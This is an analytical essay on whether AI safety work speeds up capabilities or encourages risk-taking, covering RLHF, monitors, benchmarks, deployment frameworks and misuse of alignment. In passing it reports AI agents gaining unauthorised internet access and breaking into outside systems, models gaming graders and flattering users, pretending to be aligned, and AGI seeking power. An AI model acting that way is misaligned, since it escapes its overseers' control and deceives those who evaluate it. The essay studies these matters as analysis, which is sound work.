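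The physicist Michael Nielsen was not persuaded by Christiano's defence. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he compared practical alignment work to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off, since nobody would build bombs that went off at random. He thought that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted racist messages in 2016, newspapers would still be giving AI "minor mentions".

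But one of Nielsen's later arguments weakens the charge against RLHF. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, points out that markets supply some kinds of safety very well. After the Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, crashed repeatedly, its sales never recovered, and rival manufacturers learned to build safer jets. He counts RLHF as this kind of safety, since customers can see at once if a chatbot is rude or useless. If so, companies would have paid for something like it even without alignment researchers, who could at most have developed it sooner.

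### Checkers that became teachers

RLHF is now one stage in a longer training process. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) presents it alongside a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which bases the score on whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. Developers using this method don't need a model of what people like. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this kind of training, with no human comparisons, had raised a model's score on a difficult mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 percent.

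DeepSeek's algorithm was based on the one OpenAI had used for InstructGPT but needed less computing power, so the newer method builds partly on RLHF. But OpenAI had originally developed its algorithm for games and simulated robots. No one knows whether reasoning models would have come later if researchers hadn't first gained experience with RLHF.

A more direct attempt to make reasoning trustworthy was to grade every step. A model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and developers who reward only the answer reward the bad reasoning too. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in solutions to mathematics problems and trained a reward model on them. They had a language model write 1,860 solutions to each test problem, then compared methods of choosing one. The reward model that graded steps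 chose a correct solution 78 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for one trained only on final answers and 70 percent for picking the most common answer.

OpenAI presented this as good news for alignment, because the method rewards reasoning that people can follow and approve of. Researchers often call the performance that developers give up to make a system safer an "alignment tax", and in this case the tax was negative. Someone worried about capability externalities would say that a safety project had made AI better at mathematics.

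The method's later influence is harder to trace. TechCrunch reported in 2025 that Lightman's team had been instrumental in creating OpenAI's reasoning models, the first of which came out in September 2024. OpenAI has not published how it trained them, so there is no public record of whether it used step-by-step grading. DeepSeek tried step-by-step grading and gave it up after finding that steps were hard to define and hard to grade automatically, and that the model learned to exploit the grader. DeepSeek's gains from checking only final answers suggest that step-by-step grading was not essential to the boom in reasoning models.

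*Critic models* look for mistakes in another model's work. OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, was trained to find bugs in code, and reviewers preferred its criticisms to those written by people 63 percent of the time. OpenAI built it to help the people who supply the comparisons for RLHF, who were starting to miss errors in ChatGPT's code. Better comparisons should make a model better at programming as well as safer, but OpenAI didn't publish how much CriticGPT improved either. Anthropic had already gone further in 2022 with Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and AI supplies many of the comparisons. Anthropic wanted to make the model less harmful, but cheap AI feedback is useful for training almost anything.

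By late 2025, a checker could be the main source of a model's improvement. DeepSeek trained one model to grade mathematical proofs and another to check whether the errors the grader reported were real, and rewarded a third for writing proofs that passed. The result, DeepSeekMath-V2, reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on a famously hard university competition. Alignment researchers had hoped for AI that could check work people can't easily check themselves, and DeepSeek's system comes close to that for mathematics.

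But they probably deserve little credit or blame for it. OpenAI researchers had shown in 2021 that adding a learned verifier improved a model's answers to school mathematics problems about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Anyone who wanted a model to do well at mathematics already had enough reason to build a better verifier.

### Taking models apart

Interpretability researchers try to understand what happens inside a model, partly so that people could notice if it were hiding its plans. In 2021 and 2022, researchers at Anthropic described *induction heads*, small mechanisms that find where the current word appeared earlier and copy what came after it. If a story has mentioned "Mr Dursley", an induction head helps the model predict "Dursley" the next time "Mr" appears.

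This discovery influenced the design of new models. Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues were trying to replace attention, the part of a language model that compares every word with every other and needs a great deal of computing for long texts. Their candidates were fast but poor at language. In a paper from December 2022, they used a test based on induction heads to find out what was missing, then designed a new layer, H3, that could pass it. Its successor, Hyena, whose designers also used tests from interpretability research, matched the quality of an ordinary model with 20 percent less computing for training. By the end of 2025, Nvidia and several Chinese companies had released large models that combine attention with faster layers from related lines of research.

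This is the best-documented case of interpretability improving AI, but the contribution was modest. Interpretability research provided a good test, while the layers came from years of efficiency work unrelated to safety. Nobody has shown that the models released in 2025 would have been worse or come out later without the research on induction heads.

Interpretability may add more to capability when developers use it to train models directly. In early 2026 the company Goodfire reported that it had roughly halved how often a small model made things up by training it with rewards based on the model's internal signals. This kind of improvement makes a model both safer and easier to sell.

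### How to measure a side effect

Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to measure such cases rather than argue about them. They ask anyone who proposes a safety method to report how much it improves both the safety property it targets and general ability, such as accuracy on standard tests. A method that improves only the safety property clearly helps. If it also improves general ability, its effect on overall safety is uncertain, because a more capable system can avoid accidents but can also do more damage. They showed that researchers could make image classifiers better at flagging unfamiliar pictures without making them much more accurate, so safety can improve without a large gain in capability.

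They gave learning from human preferences as an example of safety work that does also make models more capable, because "users prefer smarter models". Truthfulness was another example. A model can become more truthful by getting more facts right, by expressing less confidence when it is wrong, or by not saying things it believes to be false. Getting more facts right is ordinary AI progress, so they suggested that safety researchers concentrate on the other two.

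Hendrycks and Mazeika address the objection that some safety problems can be studied only in more capable systems. They reply that the rest of the field will build those systems anyway, and that there is plenty of neglected safety work to do in the meantime. Their reply is close to Christiano's concession about waiting.

Their test depends heavily on what counts as general ability. The InstructGPT paper reports two measures of it. RLHF would pass on standard language tests, where it left ability about the same or slightly lower, but it would fail on the judgement of people who used the model, who found it much better.

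### Do safety benchmarks measure capability?

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions, and many are presented as measuring some kind of safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues (2024) examined whether these benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting ordinary progress in AI as progress in safety.

They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each test to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted mix of test scores that differed most between models. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, so this single mix captured about 71 percent of the variation. A model's capabilities score is its value on this mix. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest models in the study,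 scored 4.85, and one of the smallest scored −7.56.

For each safety benchmark, they compared the models' ranking on safety with their ranking on capability, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the gap between a model's two ranks. Suppose the five models that rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability rank 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on safety. The squared gaps add up to 4, so ρ is 0.8, or 80 percent. If the rankings were identical it would be 100 percent, and if one were the reverse of the other it would be −100 percent.

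In the table, a higher score on a benchmark always means safer behaviour.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | questions about long texts, used in oversight research | 89% |
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral judgements | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | graduate-level science questions, used in oversight research | 78% |
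| Discrim-Eval | treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| Human jailbreaks | refusing when people try to trick the model | −31% |
| MACHIAVELLI | behaving ethically in text adventures | −50% |
| Sycophancy | not just repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP (biology) | lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with each other, so by this measure TruthfulQA has at least as much in common with them as they have with one another. About half the safety benchmarks in the study were closely tied to capability. Ren and colleagues also object that "scalable oversight", which once meant supervising AI that knows more than its supervisors, has increasingly come to mean step-by-step feedback and better mathematics.

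When scores on a safety benchmark correlate highly with capability, a company can raise its score just by building a bigger model. A high score is therefore a poor reason to believe that the company has done any safety work. Google DeepMind, for instance, reported results on part of a bias benchmark as evidence of safety, although the benchmark included that part only for comparison and scores on it had a 77 percent correlation with capability.

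A property that correlates strongly with capabilities can still be important, and a model that scores high on it can still be safer in that respect. Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should work on the problems that bigger models won't fix. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test that measured nothing would also have one. The sample of 26 models is also small. Even if the models were independent, which they are not, a correlation of 33 percent would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −6 to 64 percent.

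The study shows that more capable models get better safety scores. It can't show that safety research speeds up AI, though people sometimes cite it as evidence of that. If a training method added ten points to every model's TruthfulQA score and changed nothing else, it would have no effect on capability, but the correlation would stay at 81 percent because the models would keep the same ranking. To find out whether a safety method makes models more capable, researchers have to test the same model before and after applying it, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended.

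Some later studies have come closer to separating the two. In 2025 Ren and other colleagues released MASK, a benchmark that tries to measure honesty separately from knowledge. It uses neutral questions to find out what a model believes, then pressures the model to say something else. An answer counts as a lie only if it contradicts the model's own belief. Larger models had more knowledge but were not more honest. *Safety Tax*, also from 2025, applied the before-and-after test to reasoning models and found that training them to refuse harmful requests made them worse at reasoning, the opposite of a capability externality.

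The negative result for sycophancy has proved a fairly good warning. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered users and agreed with almost anything they said. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a form of human feedback that had made the model more pleasing but less safe.

### Should safety and capability be separate?

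Nielsen argues in his 2023 notes that the distinction between alignment and capabilities work is false, because most practical alignment work is also capabilities work. A system that understands what people want and reliably does it is safer and more useful for the same reason. In his 2024 essay, he compares such work to a car's steering wheel, which nobody regards as a safety feature that makes the car worse.

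Many alignment researchers think it is fortunate that some safety methods also make models more useful. Companies under pressure tend to drop safety measures that reduce performance and voluntarily adopt ones that improve it. RLHF spread through the whole industry within about a year of ChatGPT's release. A method that made models equally polite but half as useful would probably not have been used in products. The methods' commercial value also attracts funding for more research, though mostly for the parts that customers notice.

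The by-products of safety research could do only limited harm, at least on average. Defenders of safety research estimate that more than ten times as many people work on making AI more capable as on making it safe. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities full time and was as productive as the people already working on them, progress would speed up by less than 10 percent. Safety researchers' accidental contribution should be much smaller. Averages can mislead, though, because a handful of people can have a large effect, as those who developed RLHF did.

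Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the main danger from superintelligence is the power it would give to whoever controls it, so making it obedient and pleasant brings that power sooner without making the world better able to survive it. He fears that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, and says he desperately hopes he is wrong. He recommends favouring work that builds up institutions and defences outside the AI companies.

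That conclusion depends on which danger from AI is greatest, as well as on capability externalities. If the greatest danger is that AI will escape human control, a method that brings powerful AI a month sooner but makes it noticeably easier to control could be well worth developing. If the danger is what people will do with AI that obeys them, the same method still speeds up AI but has much less benefit. Nielsen and Christiano could therefore agree on every number in the RLHF dispute and still disagree about whether the work was worth doing.

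The evidence suggests that safety and capability can sometimes be separated. Honesty under pressure and resistance to jailbreaks did not improve automatically as models became more capable, and researchers can work on them without making models much smarter. But many other safety properties seem to improve with capability. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a Windows on Theory post by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, reports that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written rules. Its graphs are based on Barak's intuitions rather than data, and they show alignment rising with capability but too slowly to keep up with the growing stakes.

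## Would better oversight tools lead AI developers to take more risk?

A safety method can make AI more dangerous even if it doesn't make any model more capable. Companies hold back some models, and keep some jobs for people, because they can't be sure how the models would behave. A better monitor gives them less reason for this caution. They may then train a stronger model, release one they had withheld, or let AI work with less supervision.

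If a company's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) do 1,000 tasks a day and one task in 10,000 goes badly wrong, the company will have a serious failure every ten days on average. A monitor that stops 90 percent of these failures would cut that to one every hundred days. But if the company then feels safe enough to give its agents 20,000 tasks a day, it will have a serious failure every five days, even with the monitor.

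If a monitor stops a share *c* of failures, total harm rises only when the company multiplies its use of agents by more than

1 / (1 − *c*).

A company that doubles its use of agents cancels out the benefit of a monitor that stops half of all failures. It would have to use agents a hundred times as much to cancel out one that stops 99 percent, so the benefit of a mediocre monitor is much easier to lose. Only growth caused by the monitor counts against it, because companies would use more agents anyway as the agents improved. A company that also gives its agents riskier jobs will reach the break-even point sooner.

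### A dispute about debate

In July 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published experiments in which weaker language models judged the answers of stronger ones. The weak models stood in for people, who may eventually have to supervise more knowledgeable AI. In a method called *debate*, two strong models argued for opposite answers and the weak model picked the winner. Debate helped when the strong models had access to a text that the judge didn't, but the results on other tasks were mixed.

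In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter guessed that research on debate does more harm than good. The commenter worried about intelligent, well-informed decision-makers who are slightly too confident that such methods work. They might develop stronger systems faster, or trust AI in situations unlike any it was tested in. They might rely too much on alignment research done with AI's help and spend too little on deeper work. They might also stop pushing for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

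One of the paper's authors replied that this argument would count against nearly all alignment work, since every method leaves some risk and could reassure somebody. Engineers in other fields mostly ignored risk compensation and still made things safer. The author doubted, for instance, that anyone worried about it for long before putting seat belts in cars.

The author also thought the commenter was mixing up two complaints. The first is that a weak safeguard uses up the political will for a strong one. That is an opportunity cost, and it matters only if the strong one was achievable. The author put the chance of a complete ban on frontier AI research below 5 percent. The second is that reassurance makes companies speed up. If so, alarm should make them slow down, but the author expected companies to push ahead almost as fast if all work on building safe AI stopped.

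The commenter agreed that reckless companies wouldn't slow down, but expected disaster anyway unless someone restrained them. If someone did, the future would depend on more careful people, who are most likely to take more risks when reassured. The commenter did not oppose all safety work, but wanted researchers to consider risk compensation when choosing projects. Projects that expose problems nobody can yet solve seemed better in this respect than projects that make a system look ready.

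The commenter's best argument was that people can build AI without understanding it. If researchers fix the faults they know about and assume there are few others, the risk they perceive will fall much more than the actual risk. Carmakers can correct that mistake after a few crashes, but an AI failure might be too severe to recover from.

The mere possibility that developers will compensate for better oversight tools by taking more risk is a poor reason to abandon oversight research. Seat belts are a weak guide to how AI companies will respond, though, because companies and regulators make the relevant decisions, not drivers. A closer comparison is the mine owners who opened gassier seams once they had the Davy lamp. Even they seem to have offset the lamp's safety benefit without making mining more dangerous than before.

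### Safe enough for the company

A developer can take too much risk without being overconfident. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley" between very unsafe AI and very safe AI. A developer won't release a model that is likely to cause a catastrophe, because it would be hurt too. If the model is very well aligned, releasing it is good for everyone. Between these extremes, the risk is low enough for the developer to accept but too high for society.

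Some invented numbers show how wide the valley can be. Suppose releasing a model would earn its developer $10 billion, and a catastrophe would cost the developer all $50 billion it owns. Releasing the model is worthwhile for the developer if the chance of catastrophe is below 20 percent. Society as a whole, including the developer, would gain $20 billion from the release but lose $1 trillion in a catastrophe, so it benefits only if the chance is below 2 percent.

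| Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected gain from release | Does it release? | Expected effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −$5 billion | no | none |
| 15% | +$2.5 billion | yes | −$130 billion |
| 5% | +$7.5 billion | yes | −$30 billion |
| 1% | +$9.5 billion | yes | +$10 billion |

An oversight tool that lowers the risk from 30 to 15 percent makes society $130 billion worse off on average, while one that lowers it from 15 to 5 percent makes society $100 billion better off. As in Trammell's model, safety work backfires only if danger was holding the developer back. But here it can backfire when the developer simply releases the model it already has, without building a more capable one.

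Guest and colleagues add that a company can enter the valley before it releases a model, because a sufficiently capable model may be dangerous during training. Regulators can enter it too, if a partial improvement persuades them to approve a model they would otherwise have blocked.

One remedy is to make the developer bear more of the loss. If a catastrophe cost the developer $500 billion, it would release the model only if the chance of catastrophe were below 2 percent, the same threshold as society's. But a company that owns $50 billion can't pay $500 billion, so governments have good reason to license the riskiest models instead, as Guest and colleagues suggest. They still think alignment work is extremely valuable, and expect measures like this can deal with most of the problem.

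### When confidence outruns safety

Developers can also enter the valley by mistake, because they think a model is safer than it is. Guest and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to learn to grasp an object but instead learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping to the people judging it.

A method can also work on today's models and fail on stronger ones. For this reason, Guest and colleagues suggest it may have been good that Microsoft failed to use RLHF to tame its Bing chatbot in 2023. The chatbot's threats did little harm, and many people learned from them that alignment was a real problem, which they might not have noticed if the chatbot had been more polite. That reasoning applies only to failures that are easy to notice and do little harm. It doesn't justify leaving a fault in a model that can do serious damage so that the public might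 learn from it.

Companies often respond to imperfect safeguards by using several at once. Dung and Mai (2025) explain in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that several safeguards may protect little better than one if the same conditions defeat them all. The space shuttle's rubber rings had this weakness.

Dung and Mai examined seven alignment methods and seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a model that pretends to be aligned or a sudden jump in capability. Three of the methods are cheap and easy to add to ordinary training: RLHF, a version of it that uses AI feedback, and training a strong model on a weaker one's answers. All three were vulnerable to the same five conditions, and two were also vulnerable to a sixth, collusion between AI systems. Combining debate with *representation engineering*, which finds and alters a model's internal representations of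 concepts such as honesty, looked more promising. The only weakness these two methods clearly shared was that a model might behave well in training and badly in new situations.

A company that uses three oversight methods, each of which misses 10 percent of problems, might calculate that only one problem in a thousand will get past all three. If the methods usually miss the same problems, the real figure is close to one in ten. The company may then release a model that it would have held back if it had calculated the risk correctly.

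Dung and Mai's analysis is based on informed judgement rather than an experiment, and they call it highly exploratory. Two methods that share a weakness may not fail on the same occasion, and some of the seven conditions may never arise. The analysis also leaves out monitors that watch a model after training. These could catch failures that the training methods miss, though people may be less careful when they have one.

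Testing a safeguard in one setting can also give developers false confidence in another. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) reports 1,584 simulations in which ten AI agents played people in a residential facility run by an increasingly coercive authority figure. Fukui told some or all of the agents to refuse to take part in harm and to protect vulnerable people. A computer then scored each group by looking for certain words and symbols. Sexual content and private thoughts raised the score, and protective language lowered it.

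Groups with more of these instructed agents scored about 1.8 standard deviations lower (better) in English, but about 0.8 higher (worse) in Japanese. Fukui calls this reversal "alignment backfire". In a larger set of simulations in 16 languages, the instructions improved the score in eight languages and had no effect or worsened it in the other eight.

The result only superficially resembles Wilde's theory that drivers offset any safety they gain by taking more risk, though Fukui compares the two. Drivers who compensate know they are better protected and get something in return for the extra risk, such as a quicker journey. Nothing in the simulations suggests that the Japanese-speaking agents felt safer or gained anything by behaving worse. Fukui also wrongly cites Peltzman's paper as a study of seat belt laws.

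There are simpler explanations for the Japanese result. The instructions were in English even when the conversation was in Japanese. Keyword scoring could also penalise an agent for objecting to sexual coercion, because the objection might contain sexual words. The reversal was also absent from at least one of the three model families Fukui tested. The experiment is still a useful warning to any developer that tests its safety instructions only in English. It provides little evidence about training methods, because Fukui changed only the agents' instructions, not the models.

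### Permission written into policy

Some companies' official policies allow more dangerous models if the safeguards are better. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. High capabilities could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical capabilities could open up new ones. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development. An internal group recommends what is needed, and the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice.

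The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes the same approach in general terms. Companies should set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific protections at each one, and be ready to pause if those protections aren't in place. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets new legal requirements, states that the older framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

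Under rules like these, each new safeguard can let the company go ahead with a model that it would otherwise have kept back. This can be reasonable, even if it may look like risk compensation, when the remaining risk is small compared with the benefits to the people who bear it. An airline makes the same kind of decision when it grounds a plane until mechanics have fixed its engine, and then flies it.

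The framework may also be why OpenAI was waiting. If OpenAI would otherwise have released a High model without safeguards, then the framework and the safeguards together reduce risk, even though a new safeguard raises the risk from zero by allowing the release. Critics who look only at the effect of the new safeguard will miss that the framework had prevented a more dangerous release.

Still, a limit on the risk of each model doesn't limit the total risk. If a company accepts a 1 percent chance of catastrophe from each model and releases ten, the chance of at least one catastrophe is almost 10 percent. Better safeguards would help the company stay under its limit more often, and so release more models. A company that always took as much risk as its limit allowed would behave much as Wilde thought drivers do.

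A limit that isn't stated as a number, such as "sufficiently minimized," is also easy to move. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, a 2025 paper by Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, contrasts this vagueness with older safety engineering. The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit on the risk from nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. Engineers also rate protective systems on a scale whose strictest level allows a system to fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

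Traditionally, a *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies have borrowed the term for much vaguer claims, such as that a model won't "cause large-scale catastrophe". They think this is especially dangerous in military AI, where officers responsible for safety may hear familiar words, assume that a system meets the usual standards, and approve it when it has only "a veneer of safety". Talk of an arms race with China adds pressure to accept more risk.

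This could well happen, but Khlaaf and Myers West don't identify a system that a military approved because of such language and would otherwise have rejected. Armed forces also have their own reasons to want AI quickly. Khlaaf and Myers West quote the US Navy's chief information officer warning that commercial models are "not recommended for operational use cases", so at least one senior official was not misled. They have a stronger complaint about missing numbers, which also applies to civilian AI. If a company never says how much risk it will accept, outsiders can't tell whether it has started to accept more.

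### Signs of restraint in 2026

Trammell's account of how safety work could backfire is now harder to dismiss on the grounds that AI companies weren't holding back much. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the following month OpenAI slowed its development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the slowdown to the break-in and to early evidence that Astra, one of its upcoming models, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources towards safety.

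On 20 September, an agent in a training run got internet access it was not supposed to have. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI's safety case had assumed that this couldn't happen and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI stopped the run and, several days later, paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again.

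During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a stricter rule, under which OpenAI and other developers would have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. The paper conceded that nobody can yet do this as rigorously for AI as for aircraft or nuclear power.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the new safeguards. Frontier training now has no live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually try to find weaknesses in the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also reviews each model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the company now monitors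 all internal use of its models that involves tools.

These events are good evidence that safeguards affect how much risk OpenAI takes. It stopped training when it found a gap in its controls and started again once it had new ones. This is only weak evidence against the DeepMind researcher's expectation that alarm would hardly slow anyone down, because the general pause lasted less than a week. Lawmakers were also pressing AI companies to slow down, so OpenAI may have been responding to political pressure as well as danger. These events also don't show that the new safeguards raised the total risk. Without them, OpenAI might have kept training paused for months, or it might have resumed with worse safeguards.

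There are also signs that companies are holding back finished models. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believed the unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the companies should stop training new models. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow down releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even at a cost, and had already delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

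The sources were anonymous, and what employees believe may differ from what companies decide. Some employees told Mills they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety. Companies may also have commercial reasons to delay a release, such as the cost of running a very large model.

A model withheld from the public can still be used, and as Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased, and an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

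The more companies hold back models over safety concerns, the more a new oversight tool could change what they do. If a company has already trained a model worth billions of dollars and only safety stands in the way of releasing it, a convincing monitor could lead to its release within weeks. But the monitor would also make the company's internal use of the model safer. If the model is already doing dangerous work inside the company, the monitor could reduce risk overall even if it leads to an earlier release. If nobody is using the model, there is little risk to reduce yet, and the monitor's main effect may be to bring about the release.

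### Records that would settle it

To find out whether a monitor has backfired, outsiders would need to know what the company would have done without it. The best evidence would be a plan, written before the company knew how well the monitor worked, that stated what it intended to train, release and delegate. They could compare that plan with what the company did. They would also need the company's risk estimates from before and after it introduced the monitor, and a dated record of every change to its thresholds.

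Companies usually say more about how well a monitor performs than about how much they now rely on it. A monitor's catch rate measures harm per use. Total harm also depends on how many tasks agents do, what they are allowed to access, and how long they work before a person checks on them.

To study everyday decisions, a company could give a new monitor to a randomly chosen half of its teams and see whether they let their agents do more than the other teams do. This would resemble the Munich study that assigned taxi drivers to cars with and without antilock brakes. It would take little extra work, because AI companies already log most of what their agents do. But an AI company also makes a few major decisions that it can't randomise, such as whether to train its next model. For those, investigators would have to read meeting minutes to see whether anyone used the monitor as an argument for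 going ahead.

It would also help to know what companies do when a safeguard turns out to be weaker than they thought. In September, OpenAI withdrew permissions it had granted based on a faulty assumption. If companies reliably do this, mistaken confidence in an oversight tool will do limited harm, as long as they discover the mistake in time. If they loosen restrictions when a tool seems to work but don't tighten them again when it proves weaker, each overrated tool will leave them taking more risk than before.

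## Can tools built for AI safety, testing and defence be turned to harm?

Diversion is the deliberate use of a safety tool to cause harm, unlike over-reliance on a monitor, where the company is still trying to avoid accidents. The risk of diversion is clearest in biodefence, where scientists have to keep dangerous germs to develop protection against them.

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI traced the spores to a flask at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, where scientists used anthrax to test vaccines. It concluded that Bruce Ivins, the microbiologist who looked after the flask, had acted alone. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so the case never went to trial.

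The scientific evidence was weaker than the FBI made it sound. A committee of the US National Academies reviewed it at the FBI's request and reported in 2011 that the spores in the letters were consistent with those in the flask, but that science alone could not establish their origin. The FBI also relied on ordinary police evidence, such as Ivins's unusual late nights in the laboratory, which the committee was not asked to review.

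If the FBI was right, a programme meant to protect people from anthrax supplied both the spores and a person who knew how to prepare them. That would be a clear case of diversion, but it would not show that biodefence did more harm than good, because the five deaths must be weighed against whatever protection the vaccines gave. The American response to the letters created more opportunities for diversion, as spending on civilian biodefence rose from well under $1 billion in 2001 to several billion a year and many more people began to work with dangerous pathogens.

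Some researchers go further and make pathogens more dangerous to prepare for them. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters said this would show health officials which mutations to watch for, while critics feared that an accident could start the pandemic the work was meant to prevent. The two sides' estimates of the danger differed enormously. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity researcher Tom Inglesby estimated that a year of such work in one laboratory would cause between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths on average. Fouchier replied that, by his calculation, the work would start a pandemic less than once in a billion years.

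### Who decides what a model won't say?

Alignment methods can be misused without being stolen, because they make a model behave as the people using them want, whoever those people are. Ball and Hackemann (2026) warn in *Position* that alignment researchers, including themselves, are unintentionally building a "censor's toolkit".

They first point out that the definition of alignment doesn't specify whose intentions and values a model should follow. The techniques that stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre, or make it distort the facts, which users are less likely to notice than a refusal. Researchers keep improving these techniques, which gives a better tool to anyone who wants to control what people read. The tool also reaches more people as chatbots become a common source of information. A survey in six countries found that the share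 of people who used generative AI weekly rose from 18 to 34 percent between 2024 and 2025.

Every aligned model withholds something, so Ball and Hackemann distinguish misuse from ordinary caution. They count a restriction as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression, or if it serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who can't see what has changed.

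Most of their evidence comes from China, where rules issued in 2023 require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values". Chinese companies reportedly remove politically sensitive material from their training data. The regulator also reportedly expects them to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model gives "safe" answers, and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that it must refuse. About half of these prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists watched one Chinese chatbot write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

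In the American example, Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with from his chatbot, Grok. Its tone soon changed, apparently because of edits to the hidden instructions it receives before each conversation. After one edit added an instruction to be more "politically incorrect", Grok praised Hitler.

These cases show that people use alignment methods for censorship and propaganda, but not that alignment research has increased either one. Chinese censors were blocking keywords long before chatbots existed, and editing Grok's instructions took no research. Training a model to refuse thousands of political prompts does draw partly on alignment research. But without that research, the Chinese government would very probably not have let its citizens use uncensored chatbots. As Ball and Hackemann acknowledge, it can ban a model, and Western ones are already unavailable in China.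 The realistic alternative may have been worse chatbots or none, and it isn't obvious that either would have left Chinese readers better informed.

The argument is more convincing about where the research is heading. Safety researchers have good reason to make models resist jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to break its rules, but that resistance is also what a censor most needs. Ball and Hackemann describe the view that jailbreaks are "freedom insurance", like the VPNs people use to get around internet censorship.

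They still reject a halt to alignment research. People have reportedly killed themselves after conversations with badly aligned chatbots, and criminals could do more with models that had no safeguards. The stakes also rise as AI acts with less supervision. They would rather build public tests for censorship that work without developers' cooperation, keep enough competing models available that users can switch, and make developers disclose their alignment methods to independent auditors.

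### Obedient AI and the people it obeys

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, apply a similar argument to AGI, which they define as AI that is better than people at virtually every kind of intellectual work. They argue that an AGI with goals its designers didn't intend would have a reason to seek power, since power helps with almost any goal, and might take control from humanity. If the AGI has the goals its designers intended, whoever directs it would have more power than anyone has ever had, and could use it to set up a dictatorship. This kind of misuse depends on solving misalignment first, because a would-be dictator can't do much with an AGI that won't follow orders.

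Both halves of the argument are open to question. One objection to the first half is that extreme power may not be worth the effort of gaining it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that taking control would be easy for a sufficiently superior AI, and that an AI with an open-ended goal could always use more resources. A second objection is that AI may run on a mix of habits rather than pursue a single goal. They answer that any system capable enough to count as AGI would be able to plan, and a planner would notice that power is useful. They think the danger is credible enough to take seriously, though they don't regard the question as settled.

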